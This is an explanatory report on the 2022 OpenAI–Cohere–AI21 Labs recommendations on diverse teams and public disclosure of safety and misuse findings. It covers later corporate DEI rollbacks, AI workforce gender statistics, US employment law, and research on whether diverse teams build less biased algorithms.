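# Diverse Teams and Public Disclosure of Safety and Misuse Findings as Norms for AI Developers

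## What did AI developers commit to on staffing and disclosure?

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program that has learned from a great deal of text how to write, summarise and answer questions. The companies that develop LLMs are subject to some laws and also to developer norms, which are practices people expect of developers whether or not the law requires them. Two of these norms are building teams from people of diverse backgrounds and publishing what the developer learns about the safety of its models and the people who misuse them.

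On 2 June 2022, about six months before ChatGPT came out, OpenAI, Cohere and AI21 Labs published a short text that included both norms. Each company sold access to its models through an API, an interface that lets a customer's software send text to a model and get text back. The text, titled "Joint recommendation for language model deployment", appeared in OpenAI's *Best practices for deploying language models* (2022) and is called the 2022 joint statement below.

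### The 2022 joint statement

The statement is about a page long and makes seven recommendations under three headings. Under "Prohibit misuse", the companies advised developers to publish usage rules that forbid harms such as spam, fraud and astroturfing (faking a grassroots campaign), and to enforce them with tools such as content filters, rate limits and monitoring for unusual activity. Under "Mitigate unintentional harm", they advised developers to evaluate their models thoroughly, reduce bias in the training data, and document known weaknesses, since some faults remain despite every attempt to prevent them.

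Both norms appear under the last heading, "Thoughtfully collaborate with stakeholders". The staffing norm is "Build teams with diverse backgrounds and solicit broad input." The companies explained that developers need diverse perspectives to understand how a model will operate in a varied world, where an unchecked model might "reinforce biases or fail to work for some groups."

That recommendation combines hiring with soliciting input, which are quite different actions. Hiring changes who takes part in deciding whether to release a model, whereas a company can solicit input and still do what it had planned. The companies did not say which backgrounds or teams they meant.

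The disclosure commitment was to "Publicly disclose lessons learned regarding LLM safety and misuse". Its stated aim was "to enable widespread adoption and help with cross-industry iteration on best practices." "Adoption" could refer to the good practices or to language models themselves. The first reading seems more natural, but companies that sell language models had an interest in both. The commitment to disclose publicly is strong, but it covers only "lessons learned", so a company can publish what it concluded from an event while withholding the test result, the number of cases and the event itself.

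A related recommendation is to "treat all labor in the language model supply chain with respect." The companies' examples were high standards for the working conditions of people who review model outputs in-house, and clear standards for outside vendors, such as a labeler's right to opt out of a task. The recommendation covers how developers treat these workers but not who they are, although their judgments help determine what a model learns to treat as harmful.

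Five supporters supplied quotations for the announcement: Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, and Percy Liang, who directs Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models. CSET also posted a short note confirming its support. The quotations are warm but general. Microsoft spoke of the need to share best practices across the industry, and Google praised the principles and documentation. None of the five mentioned the make-up of development teams or committed to following the recommendations.

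Liang supported the 2022 joint statement, which only developers had written, but he wanted more voices from academia, industry and civil society, and he wrote that the legitimacy of the process mattered as well as the end result. He was referring to a proposal made two weeks earlier. In *The Time Is Now to Develop Community Norms*, Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) had argued that developers should not each decide alone which outside researchers may study their models. They proposed a review board drawn from universities, companies and civil society, and warned that the public would be unlikely to trust a board that developers dominated.

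### What the companies left open

The companies formally committed to very little. They wrote "we're recommending" and hoped that other providers would learn from the principles and adopt them. They set no measure of a diverse team, no deadline for publishing lessons, no audits and no penalties. The next day, the technology news site VentureBeat called the recommendations "rather abstract" and said that nobody had a real way to enforce them, even among the companies that signed. Its reporter guessed that the stakeholder heading would be the hardest to follow, and cited Google's treatment of the former heads of its AI ethics team, who had lost their jobs.

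The companies called their practices "preliminary". They expected the recommendations to change significantly and said they would update them with the wider community. No revised version seems to have followed. OpenAI's page still carried the June 2022 text in August 2026, and AI21 Labs' *Best practices for deploying language models* still contains the word "preliminary" and the promise of updates.

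After their 2022 joint statement, OpenAI, Cohere and AI21 Labs acted separately. OpenAI and six other companies made voluntary commitments to the US government in July 2023, and Cohere joined with seven more that September. AI21 Labs is on neither list of signatories in Akin Gump's *White House Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional AI Companies* (2023), a law firm's summary. A month after Cohere joined, its *U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* (2023) submission described the company's record on responsible development. It cited the White House commitments and a Canadian code of conduct but did not mention the 2022 joint statement. Cohere (2025) later issued its own safety framework.

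Unlike the 2022 text, the White House commitments were promises by the companies that signed them. The White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023) described them as "only a first step" towards binding obligations. Another law firm's summary, Morrison Foerster's *AI Leaders Commit to White House Supported Guidelines*, lists among them a promise to work towards sharing information on safety risks and dangerous capabilities among companies and governments. That is a narrower audience than the public, which the 2022 joint statement had named.

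Vague commitments are hard to check. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored 16 companies on the eight White House commitments, and the researchers had to write their own detailed rubric to do it. They listed underspecified commitments among the problems that policymakers should fix. OpenAI scored highest at 83.3%, and the average was 53%. The scores are based on what each company had made public, so a low score may mean that a company did nothing, or only that it didn't disclose what it did. The researchers recommended that companies that make public commitments also disclose, in a form others can verify, how they meet them.

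Nobody appears to have graded developers on the 2022 joint statement itself. The closest substitute is *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2023), which came out sixteen months later and checked ten developers against 100 specific items of public information. On the items about a model's risks, OpenAI earned 57% of the points, and Cohere and AI21 Labs earned 29% each. On steps taken to reduce those risks, OpenAI earned 60%, Cohere 20% and AI21 Labs zero. On the labour behind the training data, OpenAI earned 14% and the other two earned nothing. These scores are three years old, and the companies had never promised to disclose those particular items. A zero on labour means that a company published nothing that counted; it isn't evidence that the company treated its workers badly. Still, the three companies had recommended disclosure and then disclosed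 unevenly themselves, and two of them scored below the ten-company average overall.

### Who does the work, and who hears about it

"Teams with diverse backgrounds" can refer to several groups, and evidence about one need not apply to another. Team composition here means the backgrounds, professions and experience of everyone who works on a model. Staff design the model and decide when to release it. Red teams are people or automated systems that try to make the model behave harmfully so that the developer can find and fix the faults; their members may be employees or outsiders. Raters are people whom a developer or its vendor pays to judge outputs, for example as safe or unsafe. These groups differ a good deal in power, since an engineer can argue for a delay and an outside tester can write a critical report, but a rater usually only labels outputs.

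"Background" is just as broad a term, covering both demographic diversity (variety in attributes such as gender, ethnicity, age and nationality) and professional diversity (variety in training, discipline and work experience). A virologist from any country may recognise a dangerous laboratory instruction, while a Hausa speaker may catch an insult that an English-speaking colleague would miss, regardless of what either studied. A company could hire for one kind of diversity and get little of the other.

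Later guidance was more precise on these points. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, academics and civil society groups, first released *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, a detailed checklist for developers, in 2023. The guidance assigns internal safety evaluation to review teams that span ethics, security and social science. For outside red teaming, it recommends domain experts and people the model affects. It also recommends that data workers earn more than the local living wage and be able to refuse tasks.

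Developers might disclose safety findings, misuse findings and incidents. A safety finding is something a developer learns about its own model's faults or dangerous abilities, from tests or from use. A misuse finding is something it learns about people using the model to do harm. An incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or came close to it. The term includes cases where the system took an action nobody had authorised. Developers now report many safety findings in system cards, which describe a model's test results and safeguards and are usually published at its release. They report many misuse findings in threat reports, which describe misuse they detected and stopped.

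OpenAI had published findings on both safety and misuse three months before the 2022 joint statement. In *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), the company admitted that it had filtered toxic training data for its model GPT-3 less aggressively than it might have, because it had thought of the model as an internal research project rather than a product. It also said it had stopped hundreds of actors trying to misuse GPT-3. OpenAI had prepared mainly for political influence campaigns and malicious code, but it met a much wider range of abuse, including spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies. The post doesn't break down these cases, though the company said it was exploring ways to share statistics on safety incidents that year.

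Finally, disclosures differ by audience. A developer can tell the public, its rivals, the authorities or the people harmed by a fault, and each can respond differently. Telling an affected party or an authority about an incident is called notification, which new laws require in some cases. Under coordinated disclosure, a developer or researcher first tells those who can fix a flaw and publishes after an agreed delay. The delay guards against an information hazard, the risk that spreading true information will help someone do harm. The three companies mentioned only the public, while the Partnership on AI's checklist distinguishes between audiences. Under the checklist, developers should report test results publicly, unless publication would itself carry enough risk of harm, and notify regulators and partners of critical incidents.

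### The reasoning behind each norm

Both ideas predate 2022. Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021) advised research leaders to seek input from underrepresented groups, consider adding a social scientist to the team and ensure that the team was diverse. It also advised them to discuss their review process publicly and share any lessons learned. Partnership on AI wrote the paper mainly for people who publish research, but also noted that AI companies lacked the settled safety standards of an industry such as aviation, and urged them to work out deployment protocols with the wider community. According to the Partnership's *Recommendations in Practice*, researchers at Meta consulted the paper when they released the language model OPT-175B, along with their development notes and a figure for the computing power they had used. Meta belongs to the Partnership, so this is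 not an independent account.

The case for diverse teams assumes that different people notice different faults. Researchers could test this by giving the same model to a mixed group and a more uniform one, of equal size and skill, and comparing what they find. If the mixed group finds more faults, or finds faults that the other group misses, the assumption holds for that task. The case also assumes that the developer acts on what the group finds. If a junior employee notices a fault and a manager ignores it, the fault will still reach the public.

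The premise about noticing also applies to people who are not employees. Liang and colleagues began with a similar idea, that no organisation can foresee every risk of a model that people will adapt to countless uses. They concluded that outside researchers from many cultures, demographic groups, languages and disciplines should be able to examine it. If outsiders can find the faults that staff miss, wider access might serve some of the purpose that team-building has in the 2022 joint statement. Defending the hiring norm in particular requires showing that insiders add something, perhaps because they see a design early enough to change it.

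The main premise behind disclosure is that other developers will fix or avoid a fault once they have read about it. Liang and colleagues argue that without sharing, each organisation has to rediscover the same harms, with economic and social losses each time. OpenAI had capped the length of text its models could produce because it feared long misleading articles, but a pilot study then suggested that the caps had little effect on violations of its policies. For that finding to reduce harm elsewhere, it must hold for other companies' models, and someone at those companies must read it and work on a better safeguard. Those companies must also be unlikely to have discovered it soon enough by themselves. Finally, the benefit has to outweigh whatever the publication teaches people who want to abuse the models.

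Companies also have a reason not to publish their findings, because rivals get much of the benefit while the company that publishes bears the negative consequences. According to Partnership on AI, researchers and institutions keep quiet about the risks of their own work because they fear losing funding or revenue, having papers rejected, being beaten to publication by a competitor, or facing a public backlash. It advised research leaders to commend people who raise such risks. This praise may help with disapproval from colleagues, but it does little to address lost revenue.

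## Who builds AI models, and what became of the diversity commitments?

Little public information exists about who works for AI developers, so it is hard to check whether they built diverse teams. The most recent figures come from a LinkedIn study of women's share of AI jobs, published in August 2026. The study describes the industry rather than any one developer, and it deals mainly with gender, which is only one of the things "diverse backgrounds" could mean.

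### Women's share of AI jobs

LinkedIn reported shares of hires, which describe who started new jobs in a given year, and shares of jobs held, which describe everyone employed, including people who joined long ago. It drew its hiring figures from its members' profiles, according to Axios' *Women are missing out on the AI jobs boom*, and those figures cover the United States. For jobs held, it analysed about 15,000 companies in 27 countries, the insurance trade magazine Carrier Management reported. LinkedIn counted a firm as an AI company if at least a tenth of its jobs were explicitly about AI, writes the journalist Cox, who covered the study for the newsletter The Persistent.

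| Measure | Jobs | Women's share |
|---|---|---|
| Hires, US, 2025 | Jobs outside AI | 50% |
| Hires, US, 2025 | AI roles | 26% |
| Hires, US, 2025 | "Head of AI" | 20% |
| Hires, US, 2025 | "Member of technical staff" | 18% |
| Jobs held, 27 countries | AI roles at other companies | 31% |
| Jobs held, 27 countries | AI roles at AI companies | 27% |
| Jobs held, 27 countries | Executive AI roles at AI companies | 13% |

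AI laboratories commonly use the title "member of technical staff" for people who do both research and engineering, so the 18% is probably the closest available figure for the people who build the models. Data annotators, who label training examples, are split roughly evenly between men and women. Their median pay is $51,000, compared with $223,000 for members of technical staff, according to Axios. Women are therefore much better represented in labelling than in the jobs with more influence over a model's design.

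Several press reports presented women's share of hires as their share of jobs held. HR Brew's *Women hold just 1 in 4 AI roles, LinkedIn finds* does so in its headline. The trade news site CIO Dive switches from one to the other within a sentence, and Burleigh (2026), in *Women only accounted for 26% of hires in jobs with AI skills*, gives the correct measure in the title but later presents the 18% as women's share of existing technical staff. The difference matters because a workforce changes more slowly than its intake. If women make up 18% of new technical staff every year and leave at the same rate as men, their share of all technical staff will move towards 18%, but it could be higher or lower today. The gap between 26% of US hires and 27% of jobs held across 27 countries does not show a decline either, since the two figures cover different places.

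Reports also differ on what the 13% measures. CIO Dive quotes LinkedIn as describing "C-suite AI leadership roles at AI companies", which is narrower than all executive posts. Carrier Management describes it as the share of executive positions held by women with AI backgrounds, and puts the figure outside AI at about 19%. LinkedIn also found that women's share is about 15 percentage points lower in executive posts than in more junior ones. HR Brew presents those 15 points as a gap between AI companies and comparable firms, which is hard to reconcile with the roughly 6-point gap between 13% and 19%.

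Women made up 28.2% of the workforce in science, technology, engineering and mathematics, and just over 12% of its executives, according to the World Economic Forum's *Equity, Diversity and Inclusion* (2025). The shares at AI companies are close to these. Developers recruit from a pool that is already mostly men, so their hiring can't explain the whole gap. It may explain some of it, because women are more than a third of graduates in those subjects but only 18% of new technical staff.

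Press accounts of the study give no figures for individual laboratories, or for ethnicity, nationality or profession. They report that 91% of AI jobs go to people with at least a bachelor's degree, but not what those people studied, so the figures can't show how professionally diverse AI teams are.

### How the companies changed their policies

In early 2025 several large developers withdrew commitments to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programmes, which try to widen recruitment and promotion. In January, Meta told its staff that it was closing its DEI team and ending equity training and a programme for buying from diverse suppliers, in a memo published in full in Axios' *Read: Meta's memo to employees rolling back DEI programs* (2025). Meta also dropped the "Diverse Slate Approach", under which it had considered a diverse pool of candidates for each open position. It had already ended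 its representation goals for women and ethnic minorities.

The memo's two main reasons were that the law was changing and that some people had come to understand "DEI" as preferential treatment. Meta said it had never made decisions based on race or gender but that goals could create that impression. Its annual report later that month said the changes aimed to "reduce bias", according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta Annual Report Says DEI Disbanding Intends to ‘Reduce Bias’* (2025). The memo still praised "cognitively diverse teams" that differ in knowledge, skills, political views and experience, and claimed that they solve complex problems better.

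Google followed in February, telling employees that it would no longer have "aspirational goals" for representation (Bloomberg Government, *Google Ends Diversity Goals for Its Workforce in Trump Era*, 2025). In 2020 it had aimed to increase the representation of underrepresented groups among its leaders by 30% within five years. Its parent company, Alphabet, also removed a sentence from its annual report about "growing a workforce that is representative of the users we serve". The sentence's reasoning was close to that of the 2022 joint statement, for which Google had provided a supporting quotation. Google said in a statement that it was reviewing its programmes and, "as a federal contractor", evaluating what recent court decisions and executive orders required (Liedtke, *Google scraps diversity hiring goals*, 2025).

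Google later edited the web page of its Responsible AI and Human-Centred Technology team, whose work is more closely tied to models than a company-wide hiring goal is. Digital Watch's *Google revises AI team's mission statement, removing equity focus* reported that the edit, spotted by a watchdog group called the Midas Project, removed terms such as "marginalised communities" and "underrepresented groups". The edit took away a public description that outsiders could have held the team to, though it doesn't show that the team changed its work.

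OpenAI, which helped write the 2022 joint statement, also changed its wording in February 2025. Its DEI page had included a statement that the company was continuing to invest in DEI. The link now led to a page about "building dynamic teams", according to AIN's *OpenAI follows in the footsteps of Meta, Google, and Amazon* (2025), which relied on TechCrunch's reporting. The new page still includes the claim that ideas improve when "people with different backgrounds" test and debate them, which is nearly the language of 2022. AIN presented the change as forced by President Trump's new policy. The timing is consistent with that account but doesn't establish OpenAI's reasons. Neither page included a measure for tracking changes in the company's hiring.

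### What US law allows

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits employers from discriminating by race, colour, sex, national origin or religion. Fortune's *From Google to Goldman Sachs, here are the top U.S. companies backtracking* (2025) notes that hiring someone because of race or gender is illegal under Title VII in most circumstances. This was also true in June 2022, so "build teams with diverse backgrounds" could not lawfully have meant choosing between two applicants by ethnicity. Companies with diversity programmes said they were widening the pool of candidates, not choosing between applicants this way.

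Title VII can also apply to an employer that did not intend to discriminate. If a laboratory requires every applicant to pass a timed programming puzzle that screens out far more women than men and has little to do with the job, it may be liable for disparate impact. A developer can therefore face claims both for favouring a group and for using a neutral-looking rule that excludes one. In June 2025 the Supreme Court made the first kind of claim easier in some courts when it held in *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* that plaintiffs from majority groups need not meet a higher standard of proof than anyone else.

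Trump's executive orders of 2025 did not change the statute, but they increased the risk to companies. Liedtke describes an order that threatens federal contractors with financial penalties if the government finds their DEI programmes "illegal". Contractors could be liable under the False Claims Act of 1863 for three times the government's damages. The order also told federal agencies to choose large companies and other institutions to investigate. Liedtke points out that companies could not easily know which policies the administration would call illegal. That uncertainty gives contractors reason to drop programmes that a court might well have upheld. Meta's decision on candidate slates may be an example, since the practice affected whom the company considered, and Meta cited challenges to the practice rather than a ruling against it.

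In 2026 the government also retreated from disparate impact. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel argued in June that long-standing federal guidelines on employee selection rest on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII where they base liability on unequal effects alone. That opinion is the executive branch's position and does not have the force of a court ruling. In August the Labor Department rescinded its regulations under Executive Order 11246, the 1965 order on affirmative action by federal contractors, effective 26 October. On 16 October the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces workplace discrimination law, sent the White House a rule to withdraw its own version of the selection guidelines. National Law Review's *EEOC Sends OIRA Final Rule Rescinding Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* stresses that the liability comes from Title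 VII itself, so withdrawing the guidelines alone would not stop an applicant from suing.

### The end of published workforce data

Google, Meta and other technology companies began publishing workforce diversity figures in 2014, after the civil rights activist Jesse Jackson pressed them to. In November 2025 WIRED reported that Google, Microsoft and Meta would publish none that year. According to Mint's *Google, Meta & Microsoft scale back diversity data disclosures*, spokespeople confirmed the decision at Microsoft and Meta, while the claim about Google came from four employees. Apple, Amazon and Nvidia did publish new data in 2025.

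Meta gave no reason. Microsoft's chief spokesperson, Frank Shaw, told HR Brew in *Some tech companies abandon diversity reports as they go mum on DEI* (2025) that the company had "evolved beyond" a traditional report to stories, videos and "insights that show inclusion in action". Those are poor substitutes for the old reports, because a reader can't work out a trend from a video. Microsoft's last report, in October 2024, ran to 44 pages and included changes over time, pay comparisons and data on the people who were leaving, according to Turner's *Microsoft Drops 2025 Diversity Report Amid Wider DEI Retreat*.

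The 2025 orders are unlikely to be the full explanation. Mint reports that Meta's published data ran only to 2022, so Meta had apparently stopped reporting before Trump returned to office. Companies also have a defensive reason to publish less. Mondaq's *Talent, Culture And Human Capital Governance*, a guide for company boards, warns that activists, litigants or policymakers may selectively reframe what a firm discloses about its workforce.

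The number of companies describing their policies has also fallen. The Human Rights Campaign, an LGBTQ+ rights group, rates employers in an annual index. The number of Fortune 500 companies taking part fell from 377 in 2025 to 131 in 2026, according to Fox Business' *DEI disclosure participation plummets among major companies as corporate pullback continues*. Many of those that stayed away were federal contractors. The group found no drop-off in policies among companies that took part in both years, but those that left may have cut their programmes or simply stopped talking about them.

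A federal requirement to report workforce data may end too. Since 1966 the EEOC has required companies with at least 100 employees, and federal contractors with at least 50, to file an annual form called the EEO-1, which counts workers by sex, race and ethnicity in ten broad job categories. On 21 July 2026 the commission voted 2–1 to propose abolishing the form, according to *Federal civil rights agency EEOC votes to scrap 60-year-old workforce diversity reporting* (Olson, 2026). It sent a final rule to the White House on 9 November. By early December the text was not public and companies were technically still required to report, according to the law firm Duane Morris' *EEOC Moves To Finalize Elimination Of EEO-1 Reporting* (2026). In practice the collection had already stopped, because the EEOC never opened a filing window for 2025 data, and its approval to collect the data expired on 30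 November.

Losing the EEO-1 would make industry trends harder to follow, but the form was never a good way to check whether AI developers follow the staffing norm. The EEOC's public tool shows data by industry and job category, not by individual laboratory. The form's ten job categories, which range from senior executives to labourers, don't separate the people who train models from a company's other professionals, and it doesn't record employees' fields of study.

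Some states still require employers to report pay or workforce data. Illinois, Massachusetts and California, where Google and Meta have their headquarters, each have their own rules, and Colorado's begin in July 2027. A large developer may therefore have to keep collecting this data for a state regulator even as federal policy moves away from such reporting. But the state rules require employers to file the data, not publish it, so they don't replace the public reports that Google, Microsoft and Meta used to issue.

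### The dispute over targets and reports

Supporters of diversity programmes argue that employers overlook capable people when they recruit through familiar channels, and that nobody can correct this without measuring it. Abi Adamson, a diversity consultant interviewed by HR Brew, called the reports "accountability mechanisms" that could expose patterns in recruitment, pay and promotion. The EEOC has used the EEO-1 to set enforcement priorities. Sarah Steinberg of LinkedIn argues that the AI industry may take shape without the perspectives of half the workforce. Her concern depends partly on whether a team's composition changes what it builds, which is a separate empirical question.

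Critics reply that programmes which single people out by race or sex are discriminatory. Their argument is strongest against numerical targets. If a manager knows her division is behind its target, she has a reason to consider race or sex when choosing between two closely matched candidates, even though the law requires her to ignore them. She may resist that pressure, as Meta says its managers did, but an outsider would struggle to tell whether she had.

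Andrea Lucas, who chairs the EEOC, extends the objection to reporting, arguing that the annual forms may encourage employers to discriminate. *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers* (Greene, 2026) reports that the commission also calls the data unnecessary for enforcement and says in its proposal that "substantial burdens" outweigh the marginal benefits. The burden looks small for a large AI company. Duane Morris gives the EEOC's estimate as roughly $273 million a year across about 110,000 filers, or about $2,500 each. Lucas's argument is stronger, because a published number can create pressure even where no target exists. Still, employers can count their employees without favoring any group, and the count can reveal discrimination against any group, including white men. The case against reporting therefore seems weaker than the case against targets.

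Google's record partly supports each side. Between 2020 and 2024, while its leadership goal was in force, Black employees' share of leadership posts rose from 2.6% to 5.1% and women's from 26.7% to 32.8%, according to Liedtke. Women's share of Google's whole US workforce rose from 29.0% in 2014 to 33.8% in the 2024 report, a slow change for a decade of publicity. Nobody knows what would have happened without the goal or the reports. Google has since ended the goal and apparently stopped the reports, so outsiders can't compare the years before and after.

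### What a developer can still do

Much of what the 2022 joint statement recommended remains lawful in the United States. A developer can advertise more widely, recruit from universities and regions it used to neglect, and then judge every applicant by the same standard. In its memo, Meta still promises to source people "from a range of candidate pools" while never basing a hiring decision on a protected trait. Changing who hears about a job is safer than changing how the final choice is made, although what happened to the slate policy suggests that a formal rule about who must be considered can also attract a challenge.

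Hiring for professional variety carries less legal risk because a person's field is not a protected trait, so a laboratory can recruit virologists or fraud investigators. Hiring for language needs more care. A developer can require fluent Hausa for a job evaluating answers in Hausa, but it can't use nationality or ethnicity as a stand-in for the skill.

A developer can also seek outside input, as the 2022 joint statement recommended, by interviewing users, consulting community organisations and inviting researchers to criticise a model before release. Paying advisers is riskier, because critics have also attacked programmes that steer contracts towards minority-owned or women-owned businesses, and a developer that chose advisers by race could face a similar complaint. It can avoid most of that risk by choosing them for what they know from, for example, running a disability service or moderating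 a forum in a language its staff don't speak.

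## Do diverse development teams build less harmful systems?

Diverse teams might build less biased systems for two reasons. First, engineers from under-represented groups may individually write less biased systems, perhaps because they have experienced bias themselves and look out for it. Second, people from different groups may make different mistakes, so a mixed team could cancel out more of them even if none of its members is less biased than the others. Replacing an all-male team with an all-female one could reduce bias if the first reason is right, but would achieve little if only the second is, because the new team's members would still tend to make the same mistakes as each other.

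### An experiment with 400 engineers

Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020), in *Biased Programmers?*, tested both claims in a randomised experiment. They had about 400 machine-learning engineers each write an algorithm to predict how well people do in mathematics from biographical details on a job application. Each engineer then ran the algorithm on 20,000 people who were not in the training data, for a total of 8.2 million predictions. These people had all taken a standardised test for an OECD survey of adult skills, so the researchers could compare each prediction with a real score.

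Most of the engineers were attending a machine-learning bootcamp at a large research university and did the task as graded homework. They had 1.2 years of work experience on average, though 31% had worked as software engineers at a well-known company. The researchers also hired 60 freelancers, who averaged nearly four years of experience.

The researchers randomly assigned the engineers to four groups. The control group received training data with a realistic flaw, an unrepresentative sample of people. Cowgill and Dell'Acqua (2019) called this a "dataset of convenience" in the trial's public registration, *Biased Programmers?*. It fitted stereotypes about who is good at mathematics and had a selection bias against women. The second group received representative data. The third received the flawed data and a plain reminder that algorithms can be biased. The fourth received the flawed data,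 the reminder and a short, jargon-free paper on how to correct for an unrepresentative sample. The researchers also randomly varied the rewards for accuracy within each group.

To measure bias, the researchers had the algorithms assess pairs of candidates who were identical except for gender. If an algorithm predicts 270 points for a man and 262 for a woman with the same record, gender alone accounts for the 8-point difference. The algorithms took gender as a direct input, so the researchers could change it alone. In studies of human recruiters, researchers often have to signal gender through a first name, which may also suggest age or class.

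The flawed data was the main cause of biased predictions. About a third of the benefit of better data came from engineers working longer and responding more to rewards when their data was good. Cowgill and colleagues found no evidence that female engineers, minority engineers, or engineers with low scores on an implicit association test wrote less biased code. The test uses reaction times to estimate how strongly a person links gender with careers.

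The evidence gave more support to the claim about combining predictions. Prediction errors correlated within demographic groups, especially by gender. Two men's algorithms were more likely to make the same errors, so averaging their predictions didn't remove those errors. Averaging across genders improved the predictions because it added information that was just as accurate but uncorrelated.

The two inexpensive interventions had mixed results. Reminders made the algorithms more accurate, mainly by reducing the scatter of their errors rather than their bias. Engineers who understood the technical paper reduced bias, but most of those given it didn't follow its advice, and as a group they built worse algorithms than engineers who received only the reminder.

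### How far the experiment can be trusted

The finding about data is strong because the study randomly assigned who received the flawed sample. Researchers can't randomly assign gender, so the comparisons between men and women are weaker. They could reflect differences in training or experience that correlate with gender in this sample.

The four-page summary reports its results without effect sizes and refers readers to a 44-page working paper by Cowgill and colleagues for the full findings. The summary therefore supports the direction of each result but doesn't show whether the gain from averaging across genders was large enough to matter to a company.

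The experiment's failure to find a difference also doesn't show that none exists. About 29% of the engineers were women, or roughly 120 people, which is enough for a reasonable comparison. But only about 5% were Black or Latino, or around 20 people split across four groups, so the experiment could easily miss a real difference between them and the other engineers. The summary also doesn't define "minority", which matters because the sample was 52% East Asian and 28% white.

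The registration is another reason for some caution about the averaging result. Its public text includes a plan to compare men with other programmers but nothing about correlated errors or averaging. The researchers may have thought of that analysis later, or described it in a part of the plan that the registry keeps private. They ran the study twice at the bootcamp and also with freelancers, which is better than a single trial, but it isn't clear that anyone else has repeated it. They released a cleaned copy of the OECD data, so another team could set the same task without rebuilding it.

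Press coverage has confused the two claims. VentureBeat corrected its headline and text after misinterpreting the study, but the article's web address still includes the words "white men are the worst at reducing AI bias", which the experiment did not find. The corrected article concludes that diverse teams reduce the chance of "compounding biases". This is closer but still goes beyond the result, because the summary reports improved accuracy, not reduced bias. Klein (2020) wrote in *Seeking More Objective AI Algorithms*, an account of a talk by Cowgill, that biased data and "biased programmers" both affected the outcome. Her explanation was about effort and incentives, so "biased programmers" shouldn't be read as a finding about any demographic group.

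### Why averaging helps, and what it can't fix

The benefit of combining people who make different mistakes follows from a short calculation. Suppose two algorithms each predict the scores of many people. Each algorithm's errors have a spread (standard deviation) of s, and the correlation between the two sets of errors is r. If the algorithms overrate and underrate the same people, r is close to 1. If the errors of one give no clue to the errors of the other, r is 0. The average of the two predictions has an error of (e₁ + e₂)/2, where e₁ and e₂ are the separate errors, and its variance is:

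Var((e₁ + e₂)/2) = (s² + s² + 2rs²)/4 = s²(1 + r)/2

With s = 10 points and r = 0.8, the variance is 90 and the spread is 9.5 points, only slightly below the 10 points for one algorithm alone. With r = 0.2, the variance is 60 and the spread falls to 7.7 points. For a group of n people, the variance is s²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. The table applies both formulas to illustrative correlations, which were not measured in the experiment.

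| Correlation between errors | One algorithm | Average of two | Average of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 0.8 | 10.0 | 9.5 | 9.1 |
| 0.2 | 10.0 | 7.7 | 5.3 |
| 0.0 | 10.0 | 7.1 | 3.2 |

Adding more people who make the same mistakes soon stops helping. Ten similar engineers (r = 0.8) do worse than two dissimilar ones (r = 0.2). Even an unlimited number of similar engineers would do worse than those two, because the spread of their average never falls below s√r, or 8.9 points.

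A dissimilar partner can be the better choice even if somewhat less accurate. If the first engineer's errors have a spread of 10, and the partner's have a spread of t and correlate 0.2 with them, the variance of the average is (100 + t² + 4t)/4. This is below the 90 for two similar engineers as long as t is less than about 14. Above that, the partner's larger errors outweigh the benefit of the lower correlation.

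Averaging does not remove a bias that both algorithms share. If each underrates women by 5 points on average, the average of their predictions also underrates women by 5 points, whatever the value of r. If one underrates women by 8 points and the other by 2, the average is again 5, which is worse than using the less biased algorithm alone. Biases cancel only when they point in opposite directions. The engineers in the control group all used training data with the same flaw, so it is unsurprising that the bias came mainly from the data and that averaging improved accuracy.

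More accurate predictions can still prevent harm, even if any average disadvantage to women remains. Suppose an applicant loses a job if the algorithm underrates her by 20 points or more, and errors are normally distributed. About 1.8% of applicants would lose a job this way with the similar pair, compared with about 0.5% with the dissimilar pair.

But development teams rarely work this way. Cowgill's engineers worked alone, and the researchers combined their predictions afterwards. In a company, colleagues share code, persuade each other to use the same approach and usually release one model. If a manager picks one engineer's design and discards the rest, the company gets no benefit from averaging, however diverse the team is. A developer could copy the experiment by having two people build the same component separately and combining the results, but it would pay for the work twice.

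### What people on AI teams report

The researchers in the experiment had already chosen the question, supplied the data and decided how to score the answers, so the engineers had little opportunity to use their life experience. Developers make these choices themselves, and a team's composition may matter more when they do.

de Souza Santos, Baldassarre and Magalhaes (2026), in *The Role of Team Diversity in AI Systems Development*, studied this wider kind of work. They drew on interviews with 25 professionals from four AI projects at one software company, which operates in Brazil and Portugal. The projects included a sign-language translator and a facial recognition system for a cosmetics company. The interviewees described six benefits of diverse teams: noticing bias, developing empathy with users, recognising discrimination, making fairer decisions, combining expertise on difficult problems,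 and providing a continuing safeguard against bias.

One interviewee said that having a deaf person on the project "completely changed the way we worked". Another said that without deaf colleagues the team would have spent a lot of effort and money trying to understand the problem. The same interviewee also described revising a dataset to include people with vitiligo, which causes pale patches of skin, because standard models had failed to represent them.

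These accounts suggest that diversity could help a great deal when an engineer's background gives them knowledge relevant to the project, an effect the Columbia experiment couldn't pick up. A deaf engineer knows things about sign language that a hearing engineer would have to learn. But being a woman gives an engineer no such advantage in spotting which people are missing from a spreadsheet of OECD test scores.

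But de Souza Santos and colleagues relied on interviewees' reports of these benefits and did not measure them. They did not compare the projects with similar ones run by less diverse teams, count the faults each team found, or test the finished systems on different groups of users. An interviewee may sincerely but wrongly believe that a colleague's presence prevented a fault. A less diverse team might have found the same fault in routine testing or by interviewing a few users.

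The way the researchers recruited and questioned people also favoured positive answers. They chose projects whose staff were available and whose employer would let them talk, then asked participants to suggest colleagues. They asked how diversity affects the detection and reduction of bias, and they knew who the interviewees were. Nobody reported conflict over diversity, although other studies of software teams have found it. The researchers acknowledge that people may have given socially acceptable answers. The sample varied in gender and profession but much less in ethnicity, with 20 white participants and one Black participant out of 25.

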